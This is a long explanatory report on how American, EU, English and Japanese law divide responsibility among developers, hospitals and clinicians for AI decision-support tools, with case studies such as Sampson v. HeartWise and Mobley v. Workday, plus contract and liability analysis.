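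The fourth criterion requires the most work for the guideline tool. In the FDA's closest example, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates any information missing from the record. The blood pressure tool should do the same. A later version would become a device if it read scans or gave advice directly to patients. It would also become a device if it told emergency staff what to do in the next few minutes, even if it used only written notes. For example, the FDA considers software a device if it decides whether to transfer a stroke patient, even when it reads the radiologist's reported findings rather than the scan.

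These results affect the hospital as well as the developer. Before buying the sepsis alert, the hospital should ask for proof of FDA clearance or approval and check that this covers its patients and intended use. The guideline tool may not have had an FDA review, so the hospital has to do more of the testing itself. Device status does not determine who was negligent after a death, but it is awkward for a hospital to argue that the nurse was an adequate check on an urgent alert when the regulator assumes that she probably lacks the time to review its basis.

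### Is it enough that a doctor could check in principle?

Given enough time, a doctor could look up almost any guideline, read the studies and work out the answer alone. If that possibility were enough to meet the fourth criterion, every tool for non-urgent decisions would escape review.

Two of the FDA's examples show that it is not enough. In the first, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies. The FDA still classifies the software as a device, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information the software took from the record. She isn't told how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnicities, or whether the developer tested the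 software on separate data, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. She also can't see which factors most influenced the recommendation.

In the second example, software ranks treatments for depression based on a database of clinical studies. It shows which patient information it uses, but it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies closest to the patient. Although a determined doctor might find those studies in a library, the FDA treats the software as a device because the developer has to give the doctor ready access to the information needed to check the ranking.

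Part of the objection still holds, because the criterion concerns whether the software enables a review. A developer can meet it without showing that doctors perform one or catch errors when they do. The FDA says that some developers may need to test this with users, but it makes no specific recommendations about which tests would be adequate. Developers can ask the agency for a ruling, but the guidance does not require them to ask before concluding that their product is exempt. A fully documented tool can also be impossible to check during an appointment. If it bases a recommendation on twelve studies and each takes 15 minutes to read, a full review would take three hours per patient.

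A hospital can solve most of this by dividing the work. Before the hospital adopts the tool, a specialist reads the studies once and records which kinds of patients they cover. The doctor then only has to check whether her patient is one of those kinds and whether the tool has the right facts. After an error, it would be fair to ask the doctor whether the patient matched the studies, and to ask the specialist and the managers about the studies themselves. The hospital should also ask any developer that claims the exemption for evidence that ordinary users can find planted errors, since the exemption rests on the assumption that they can review the advice.

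### Other American rules

The device rules fall mainly on the developer. A separate federal rule on discrimination applies to hospitals, doctors and others that receive federal health funding, whether or not the FDA regulates the software. It comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper flowcharts as well as AI. Recipients must make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools they use take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. This duty has applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but its ruling did not cover this duty.

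If the sepsis alert uses age, the hospital therefore has to know that and consider whether older or younger patients are missing out on care as a result. The rule does not forbid the use of age, which can be medically relevant. Its main weakness is that a tool can discriminate without using any listed characteristic, for example because its training data contained few patients from some groups. The required search for listed inputs would not reveal this problem, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The hospital's safety officer should look for it by comparing results across many patients.

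Hospitals need information from developers to do this, and federal health IT rules were meant to provide some of it. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health record systems have had to give users access to standard information about the predictive tools they supply, such as their intended use, training data and test results. In December 2025, the office responsible for the rules proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital should check what became of the proposal before relying on the requirements. Writing the same disclosures into purchase contracts is safer, and also works for software sold separately from the record system.

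Several states require a clinician to review or make certain decisions. Most of these laws concern insurers that refuse to pay for care:

- In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. An AI tool may not do so.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to review such refusals individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
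- In Texas, since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.
- In Illinois, since August 2025, AI may not make independent decisions in psychotherapy, and a licensed professional has to review and approve any treatment plan it produces.

Such laws prevent fully automatic refusals, but reviewers can comply on paper by signing with little thought. California's law requires a competent reviewer but sets no minimum time per case. Arizona's wording is stronger, because an insurer whose directors approve hundreds of refusals an hour would struggle to show independent judgement. To enforce either law, an investigator would need the same evidence as in a hospital, including the number of cases, the time available and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

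### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the developer (the "provider") and the organisation that deploys the system (the "deployer"). When a hospital nurse uses a system, the deployer is normally the hospital, but a doctor in independent practice can be both deployer and user. The main rules apply to "high-risk" systems.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help them remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest aim, given how little AI training protected the doctors in Pakistan. A developer that takes the article seriously would show users information that helps them recognise a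 doubtful recommendation, such as the age of each laboratory result.

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. These terms correspond closely to several of the earlier questions about residual control. The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital could hardly claim to support nurses who need 810 minutes for their reviews and have 405. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026), hospitals must also follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs, report serious incidents and make sure that its input data are sound. The last duty matters for the laboratory that changed its lactate machine, because the hospital, not the developer, controls those results.

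Agkatsev and colleagues also include a duty to tell patients that a high-risk system is in use and, for public services such as health care, a duty to assess its effects on fundamental rights. However, the Act ties both duties to the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients but not medical decision support in general. Whether a hospital has these duties for its sepsis alert may therefore depend on whether staff use it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

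The review concludes that ultimate responsibility for using medical AI lies with doctors, who need suitable training. That doesn't follow from Articles 14 and 26, which give the developer and the hospital their own duties and leave compensation to other laws. If a hospital gives a doctor no training or no authority to reject the output, it has breached its duty, whatever the doctor then does.

### How the AI Act and the device rules fit together

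Most medical decision support is high-risk under the AI Act because of how the EU regulates medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software used for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. On that wording, the sepsis alert could well be class III. An independent "notified body" must assess software in class IIa or above. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system that needs this assessment is automatically high-risk under the AI Act, so the developer has to satisfy both sets of rules.

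In the EU, unlike in the United States, the guideline tool is not exempt from device regulation just because doctors can check its advice. It would probably be in class IIa or higher, because doctors use its output to choose treatments. If it also counts as an AI system under the AI Act, it is high-risk. (A program that only applies fixed rules written by people may not count as AI, but it can still be a device.) EU law requires human review in addition to regulating the product, whereas American law treats the doctor's review as a reason not to regulate it. The European approach protects doctors better from tools they can't really check, but it also requires manufacturers of simple, checkable tools to pay for an outside assessment.

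Hospitals do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), its changes were in force by 29 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, instead of 2 August 2026;
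- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which include medical devices, instead of 2 August 2027.

The EU chose fixed dates because the technical standards, guidance and assessment arrangements were not ready. Some older systems may be exempt for longer, since the Act has a grace period for products already on the market, provided their developers do not significantly alter them. In the meantime, the device rules still apply. A hospital gains little by waiting to train its staff, however, because poor oversight can harm patients as easily before 2028 as after.

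Hospitals' duties could also shrink before they take effect. Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, regretted in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the Omnibus had not exempted medical devices. They may still get much of what they want through a separate reform of the device regulations, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

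The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) opposes this and wants to keep the current regime, including its provisions on deployers' training. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that clinicians would lack clear advice about when to trust or doubt an AI system. These objections are convincing. A product assessment can show that the sepsis alert displays a result's age, but not that the ward has enough nurses to read it. Manufacturers mainly object to proving similar things twice, and the EU could address that by merging the two product assessments while leaving the hospital's duties in place. The Omnibus already lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules.

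The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

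### England's two safety standards

England already has separate safety standards for manufacturers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and for the health organisations that deploy them (DCB0160). Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They apply whether or not a system uses AI, and in addition to the United Kingdom's medical device rules.

Each side has to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced, registered clinician trained in risk management. Each keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it would be, and what anyone has done about it. Each also writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to release or use.

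The sepsis software that relies on an outdated blood result shows how the two standards work together. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer records the hazard, estimates the risk and adds a control, such as displaying the result's age. It then tells its customers what risk remains. Under DCB0160, the hospital can't just adopt the manufacturer's safety case. It assesses the risk again in its own conditions, because its laboratory may be slower than the manufacturer assumed and the manufacturer can't know how many nurses work on the ward at night.

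A hazard log can also expose controls that depend on users doing more than they can. Suppose the manufacturer's only control is "the clinician reviews every alert". The hospital's safety officer has to decide whether the ward can do this. If staff have time to review only half of the alerts properly, she can't honestly record the control as effective. She has to find another control or refer the remaining risk to someone with the authority to accept it. If a patient later dies after an unreviewed alert, the log should show who knew that staff lacked time and who accepted the risk.

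The standards can't guarantee good judgement. A hospital could fill in a log with optimistic estimates, and a safety case written before launch can become outdated when the software or staffing changes. The versions most hospitals know date from 2018, and NHS England has since been reviewing the standards. But their basic division of work suits decision support better than a general statement that clinicians remain responsible, because it requires two organisations to explain what they rely on the clinician to do.

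The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, applies its ordinary professional standards to AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when using it and should work within their competence. Under the council's main guidance, *Good medical practice*, doctors should also act when equipment, policies or systems put patients at risk, correcting the problem if they can and raising a concern. A doctor who knows that the sepsis alert often uses old results and says nothing may therefore breach a professional duty even if she treats her own patients well. The council regulates doctors as individuals, so it has no reason to set out what a software company or a hospital owes, but its position doesn't make doctors solely responsible.

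### Japan's 2018 notice

*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry that treats AI as a tool for assisting doctors and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the doctor. The notice concerns Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which reserves the practice of medicine to doctors, so it mainly addresses who is practising medicine when software suggests a diagnosis. It does not fully settle who should pay when the software is wrong.

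Ueda and colleagues consider a doctor who suspects an abnormality on a scan, sees that the AI has found none, and withdraws the finding. If the patient is then harmed, the doctor can't use the AI's output as an excuse, because the notice expects doctors to reach their own conclusions. But the hospital may also be liable as the employer, and the vendor may have failed to explain the system's limits. In their view, a vendor may need to do more than state in its terms of use that the doctor makes the final judgement. It might have to supply accuracy figures and a procedure for when the doctor and the AI disagree.

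They think the ministry's approach made sense when hospitals were just starting to use AI, because it preserved familiar rules on doctors' duties and postponed harder questions. They now want it reassessed, since AI has more influence over which patients doctors see first and what they decide. Their example supports this, because although a doctor who withdraws a correct finding has made an error, a hospital that gives no guidance on disagreements with the AI has made that error more likely. Japan also has no clearly established duty to tell patients about AI's role in a diagnosis, so patients may not know there was a disagreement to ask about.

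### Duties by party and jurisdiction

The table covers the main duties described above and their status in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Developer | Deploying organisation | User | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Meet the device rules unless the software meets all four criteria; disclose information about predictive tools supplied with certified record systems | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision support tools | The same duty on discrimination, for doctors who receive federal health funding | FDA guidance reissued January 2026; discrimination duty since May 2025; disclosure duty since January 2025, with removal proposed in December 2025 |
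| United States, selected states | No separate duty in the laws described | Insurers: leave refusals of care to a qualified clinician (California, Arizona) | Review AI-generated diagnostic records and tell patients (Texas); approve AI-generated therapy plans (Illinois) | In force since 2025, or July 2026 in Arizona |
| European Union | Meet the device rules; design the system for effective oversight (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support; look after input data and logs (Article 26) | Carry out the oversight that the organisation assigns | Device rules in force; Articles 14 and 26 apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless the device reform changes this |
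| England | Keep a hazard log and safety case for the product (DCB0129) | Keep a hazard log and safety case for local use (DCB0160) | Answer for own decisions, work within competence and report unsafe systems (General Medical Council, for doctors) | Mandatory standards, under review; professional guidance in force |
| Japan | Probably explain performance, limits and risks, under contract and general negligence law | May be liable for harm caused by the doctors it employs | Reach an independent conclusion and bear final responsibility for the diagnosis | Notice issued in 2018; Ueda and colleagues call for a reassessment |

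## Holding the developer to account

Regulators can make a developer show that its software is safe to sell, but a harmed patient or their family usually has to sue for compensation. Because the doctor had the final say, the developer can argue that its contract left medical judgement to the doctor, that the doctor's decision caused the harm, or that it warned the doctor and so had no duty to warn the patient. In the United States, leaving the decision to a clinician can also keep software outside device regulation, so the family has no official assessment to rely on.

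### Sampson v. HeartWise

In December 2014 an Alabama man, Lowell Sampson, died at 56 of a congenital heart defect. His family wanted to know whether they had inherited it, and his daughter, a nurse, recommended Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville. The two family doctors who owned the clinic ran a heart-screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. The Alabama Supreme Court described what followed in its 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

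Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software compared the measurements with built-in protocols and produced a report marking each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

Lowell's son Joshua, aged 29, had the tests in August 2015. The clinic's ultrasound technician measured his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the report classed the measurements as normal. One of the doctors also read his electrocardiogram as normal, though a cardiologist who testified for the family said the recording was too poor to interpret. According to the same doctor, nobody interpreted the ultrasound images while Joshua was alive. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Joshua and, his mother testified, advised him to lose weight, exercise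 and give up tobacco, but otherwise gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle thickens.

Under the licence, Isaac Health kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Joshua's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld only part of that ruling.

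| Claim | Result in the Supreme Court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | The alleged errors were in diagnosis and care, which were the doctors' job |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Sent back to the trial court | There was enough evidence that Joshua had relied on HeartWise's website |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Sent back to the trial court | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |
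| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | Joshua had already arrived for his appointment when he saw the clinic's sign and brochure |

The court read the licence as requiring HeartWise to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report. HeartWise could therefore be at fault for wrong data or inaccurate protocols, but Alicia had alleged neither. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not included that argument and her own experts didn't support it. Her cardiologist said the programme suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. The court added that Alabama's malpractice statute governs errors in medical care, and Alicia had conceded that it didn't apply to HeartWise.

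Bettelheim is too simple in attributing HeartWise's escape to the licence alone. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, so a family with evidence of a faulty protocol would have a much better case. The fraud claim survived. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate months of experimentation in finding the right diagnosis, but in court the company described the programme as screening, not diagnosis. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or contributed to the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. One judge would have rejected the fraud claim as well, because Joshua had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister.

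HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray machine, whose images a doctor has to interpret. The comparison fits the tests better than it fits the report, which included an interpretation ("normal") of measurements from images nobody had interpreted. The doctors had the final say and could have examined the images, so they have a lot to explain. But a report that lists a heart chamber as normal makes it less likely that anyone will examine them. Alicia's experts did not make this argument, and courts outside Alabama don't have to follow the ruling.

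### The learned intermediary doctrine

American law gives developers another possible defence, which courts created for prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product might harm. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet this duty by giving an adequate warning to the doctor. A federal appeals court named the doctrine in 1966, in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks against the benefits, and controls whether the patient gets the drug. The doctrine doesn't excuse an inadequate warning, and it generally doesn't defeat a claim that the design was defective.

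The doctrine fits decision support poorly when the doctor can't inspect the system's reasoning. If a label warns that a drug can damage the kidneys, the doctor can test the patient's kidneys, choose another drug or repeat the test a month later. A warning that the sepsis software misses one case in five is much harder to act on. The nurse can't see why a particular patient scored low, and the screen doesn't distinguish the ten missed patients from the 855 who don't have sepsis.

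Doctors also don't know which patient will have a rare reaction to a drug, as a developer could point out, but they choose the drug for the patient, can discuss the risk with him and know what symptoms to look for. The nurse did not choose the software, and she has nothing to respond to when it misses a case.

The hospital can make better use of the warning, because it can change the threshold or pay for extra checks on unflagged patients. A court applying the doctrine to decision support should therefore ask whether the warning reached someone who could act on it in the time available. "Verify all outputs" would fail that test on a ward where staff have time to review only half the alerts. A message that the score is unreliable because the lactate result is 22 hours old would probably pass.

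Courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends to AI advice, and the *Sampson* court did not rely on it. The doctrine may also give less protection to companies that advertise to patients. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to let a drug company rely on it for a product marketed directly to consumers, partly because such marketing weakens the assumption that patients depend only on their doctors for information.

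### What a claimant has to prove

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), treats surgeons as the ultimate decision-makers but says that developers may be liable for defective design or failure to warn. Negligence and misrepresentation are two other grounds for liability. The requirements vary between American states but are usually as follows.

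| Route | What the claimant must prove | Example from the sepsis software | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer practical one existed, and this caused the harm | It calculates scores from old results without showing their age | Some courts have treated software as a service and not a product |
| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning, and a proper one would have prevented the harm | It never told hospitals that the score depends on lactate | The learned intermediary doctrine |
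| Negligence | The developer owed the patient a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm | It released an update without testing it | The contract may give the task to someone else |
| Misrepresentation | The developer made a false statement about an important fact, someone reasonably relied on it, and harm followed | It advertised that the alert catches 95% of cases when it catches 80% | Patients rarely see what a developer tells hospitals |

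A family can have good evidence of a fault and still be unable to prove that it caused a particular death. Suppose the developer never disclosed that its software uses lactate, and the laboratory's new machine doubled the misses from 10 to 20 in every 50 patients with sepsis. If the software would have missed 10 of those 20 anyway, the chance that the fault affected any one of them is 50%. A civil claimant usually has to show a chance above 50% that the fault caused the harm. On the statistics alone, all 20 families would lose, even though the fault caused half of the misses.

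The developer could settle the question by rerunning the software on the patient's stored data with a corrected lactate value. If an alert then appears, the fault caused the miss, though the family would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved him. The test is possible only if somebody kept the data and the right version of the software.

Federal law blocks many state-law claims against the makers of some medical devices. This protection is strongest for devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. It is much weaker for devices that the FDA cleared because they were similar to existing ones, and most AI devices have reached the market this way.

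### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes such claims easier. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Covington (2025) lists AI and other software among the products the directive brings into scope. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

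HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two changes that help claimants do this. A court can give them access to evidence, and it can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. If a developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume a defect. A court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. For the lactate figures, access to evidence may matter more than the presumptions, because it could give the family the data needed to rerun the software.

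The directive also limits how far the user's final say protects a developer. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It can't pay the patient less because a doctor also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards. A clause like HeartWise's could still help show what the product was for and how much safety a person was entitled to expect from it.

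Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, so older software generally stays under the previous rules. By September 2026, only three of the 27 member states had done so, and twelve more had draft legislation, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't sue a private developer on the directive alone, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

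In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a breach of a relevant duty had affected an AI system's output if the claimant showed that the breach had occurred and had probably had that effect. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for poor staffing or training therefore still depends on ordinary national negligence law.

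As a result, an injured patient in the EU may find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital, which reverses the incentive Lawton and colleagues described in England. The new directive doesn't apply in England, so their prediction still stands there. The withdrawn law could also have helped people outside medicine, such as job applicants who suffered discrimination by recruitment software. The Product Liability Directive covers physical and psychological injury and damage to property or data, but not the loss of a job opportunity.

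### Mobley v. Workday

An American case is testing whether job applicants can sue the developer of a hiring tool under discrimination law. Workday sells software that helps employers sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday has answered that its customers make the hiring decisions.

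In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that an agent can itself be liable when an employer delegates traditional hiring functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

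A second ruling, on 22 June 2026, went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also allowed a claim that the software used signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a substitute for disability. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

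In May 2025 the court had also let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for allowing such a claim as low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up this group and refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

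In these filings, Workday uses its customers' final say to argue against group claims. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that the court would have to consider its role job by job. If the court agrees, each applicant could still sue, but few would pay lawyers and statisticians to contest one rejection. The customers' final say would then protect Workday in practice, even though the judge has held that it might be liable.

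Workday has a good point when it says that nothing shows its features scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert had no age data to analyse and declined to give an opinion on causation. Its argument that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not is weaker, because most job applications end that way. Detecting discrimination would require comparing how often similar applicants of different ages were rejected with and without the feature.

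The two American courts treated the human decision differently, partly because the claimants alleged different things. Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of errors in tasks that were the doctors' responsibility, while Mobley accuses Workday of carrying out part of the employer's task. A claimant is more likely to overcome the final-say defence by identifying exactly what the software did than by blaming the developer for the whole decision.

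### Terms for the purchase contract

An organisation can avoid some of these disputes by settling the developer's duties before it buys. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) advises employers to ask vendors for their bias-testing documents and for contractual assurances, but a hospital buying the sepsis software needs more than these.

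| Term | What the developer should agree to | Use after a patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Test the software on the hospital's own past patients before launch and report misses and false alarms, including for the main patient groups | Shows what both sides knew about its accuracy |
| Known limits | List the inputs, the units, the patients it was not tested on and the situations in which staff shouldn't use it | Shows whether the hospital used it properly |
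| Updates | Give 30 days' notice with test results, except for urgent safety corrections, and let the hospital delay or reverse an update | Shows which version was running and who approved it |
| Logs | Store every calculation, including those that raised no alert, with its inputs, threshold, version and time, and rerun cases on request | Shows whether a fault changed the result |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance across all customers and report faults found elsewhere | Shows when the developer should have known |
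| Insurance | Carry enough cover, prove it every year and keep it after the contract ends | Provides money for a successful claim |

The hospital should accept duties too, such as reporting missed cases and giving notice before its laboratory changes a test. The contract should also include the developer's sales claims, because many contracts state that the written terms are the whole agreement, and a hospital may then struggle to enforce promises made only in a brochure.

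A local validation can be too small to be useful. If the software catches 40 of 50 patients with sepsis in the test, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 160 of 200, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. The contract should therefore specify the number of sepsis cases as well as the number of patients. It should also call for a report on which cases the software misses. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a system with high overall accuracy can still fail in specific important cases, and advise institutions to examine the kinds of errors as well as the rate.

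The hospital should also check how much insurance the developer has, because one fault can harm patients at many hospitals. If a developer has $5 million of cover in total and a faulty update leads to a $1 million award at each of 50 hospitals, the policy pays a tenth of what the developer owes. Many liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the hospital should require the developer to keep its cover after the contract ends.

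The contract can state that clinicians decide on treatment, but it should also state that the developer is responsible for the calculation, the information on the screen and the accuracy of its own statements. Otherwise, the developer may later argue that clinicians were responsible for detecting its errors because they made the treatment decisions.

### Who pays under two indemnity clauses

The following two invented clauses would divide the same losses very differently:

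- **Clause A.** Because the hospital's staff make all treatment decisions, the hospital covers the developer for any patient's claim involving the software, whatever the cause.
- **Clause B.** The developer covers the hospital and its staff to the extent that a defect, an untrue statement or a breach of contract by the developer caused the harm. The hospital covers the developer to the extent that negligence by its staff or an unreported local change caused it.

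Suppose a court awards a patient's family $1 million.

| What went wrong | Who pays under clause A | Who pays under clause B |
|---|---|---|
| The software used an outdated result and hid its age | Hospital: $1 million | Developer: $1 million |
| A doctor with full information negligently dismissed a correct alert | Hospital: $1 million | Hospital: $1 million |
| The court blames the hidden age for 60% of the harm and poor staffing for 40% | Hospital: $1 million | Developer: $600,000; hospital: $400,000 |

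Clause A makes the hospital pay for faults it can't correct. The developer could correct them for all its customers at once, but the clause removes much of the financial reason to do so. A doctor in private practice who signs such a clause may also have no insurance for the bill, because many professional liability policies exclude liability accepted by contract.

Clause B is fairer, but someone has to establish the cause, which again depends on the logs. It is also worth little if the developer has neither money nor insurance, because the hospital could then have to pay most of the developer's share. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get clause B. It could negotiate jointly with other hospitals, or at least strike "whatever the cause" from clause A and refuse to cover the developer's own negligence.

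### Developers' replies

Developers object that they can't control how customers use their products. In *Sampson*, the family's own cardiologist thought the clinic had tested the wrong kind of patient. Hashimoto and colleagues note that users can get around controls against inappropriate clinical use of general-purpose language models by rewording their requests. It would be unfair to make a developer pay for misuse that it clearly warned against and couldn't reasonably prevent. Their objection is less convincing when the misuse is predictable and easy to block. If a screening programme is unsuitable for people under 40, for example, the software can refuse to produce a report for them.

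A developer can fairly cite a customer's local changes in its defence if the customer made them without telling the developer, but this defence is weaker if the developer offered the setting. A company that lets hospitals choose between five alert thresholds can test all five and publish the results. If a hospital modifies the system to use a sixth, the hospital should test it. The logs should record every change to the settings, because otherwise neither side can prove which threshold was in use.

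Developers also fear open-ended liability, with good reason. If 50 hospitals each have 50 patients with sepsis a month and the software misses one in five, it misses 6,000 a year even when it works as described. A developer that had to compensate every missed patient who came to harm might withdraw the product, although it also flags 24,000 patients with sepsis a year, some of whom staff might otherwise have noticed too late. Developers should therefore be liable for defects, misleading statements and broken promises, not for every missed case. A hospital can also reasonably agree to cap what the developer owes it at the amount of the required insurance, provided the cap doesn't apply to faults the developer knew about and concealed.

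## How courts and juries judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A family that can't prove a fault in the software can still sue the doctor who used it. To prove negligence, the family must show that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. Treating a patient creates the duty, so most disputes concern the other two points. American courts traditionally judged doctors by what their colleagues customarily did, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under either test, each side usually hires expert witnesses and the jury decides whom to believe. A doctor can make a wrong decision without being negligent if a competent colleague could have made the same one with the same information.

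An AI recommendation may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Little exposure, because the patient got the right treatment | Exposed if a competent doctor would have doubted the advice, especially if it departed from standard care |
| Doctor rejected it | Exposed if the doctor's own choice fell below standard care, or if a competent doctor would have accepted the advice | Little exposure, because the doctor prevented the harm |

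Patients who got the right treatment seldom sue, because negligence requires an injury. A radiologist therefore gets no credit in court for correctly dismissing a hundred false alarms, but a single wrong dismissal can lead to a lawsuit.

### Does standard care still protect the doctor?

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analysed how American law would probably treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice. In one of its examples, a doctor consults software about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. Later experiments borrowed this example, with a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks and an unusual one of 4,500 mg.

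On their reading of the law, liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation of 4,500 mg and harms the patient is exposed to liability. A doctor who rejects it and gives the standard 900 mg is probably not liable, even if the higher dose would have worked. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the paper's warning that doctors may reject better treatments, "in some cases to patients' detriment".

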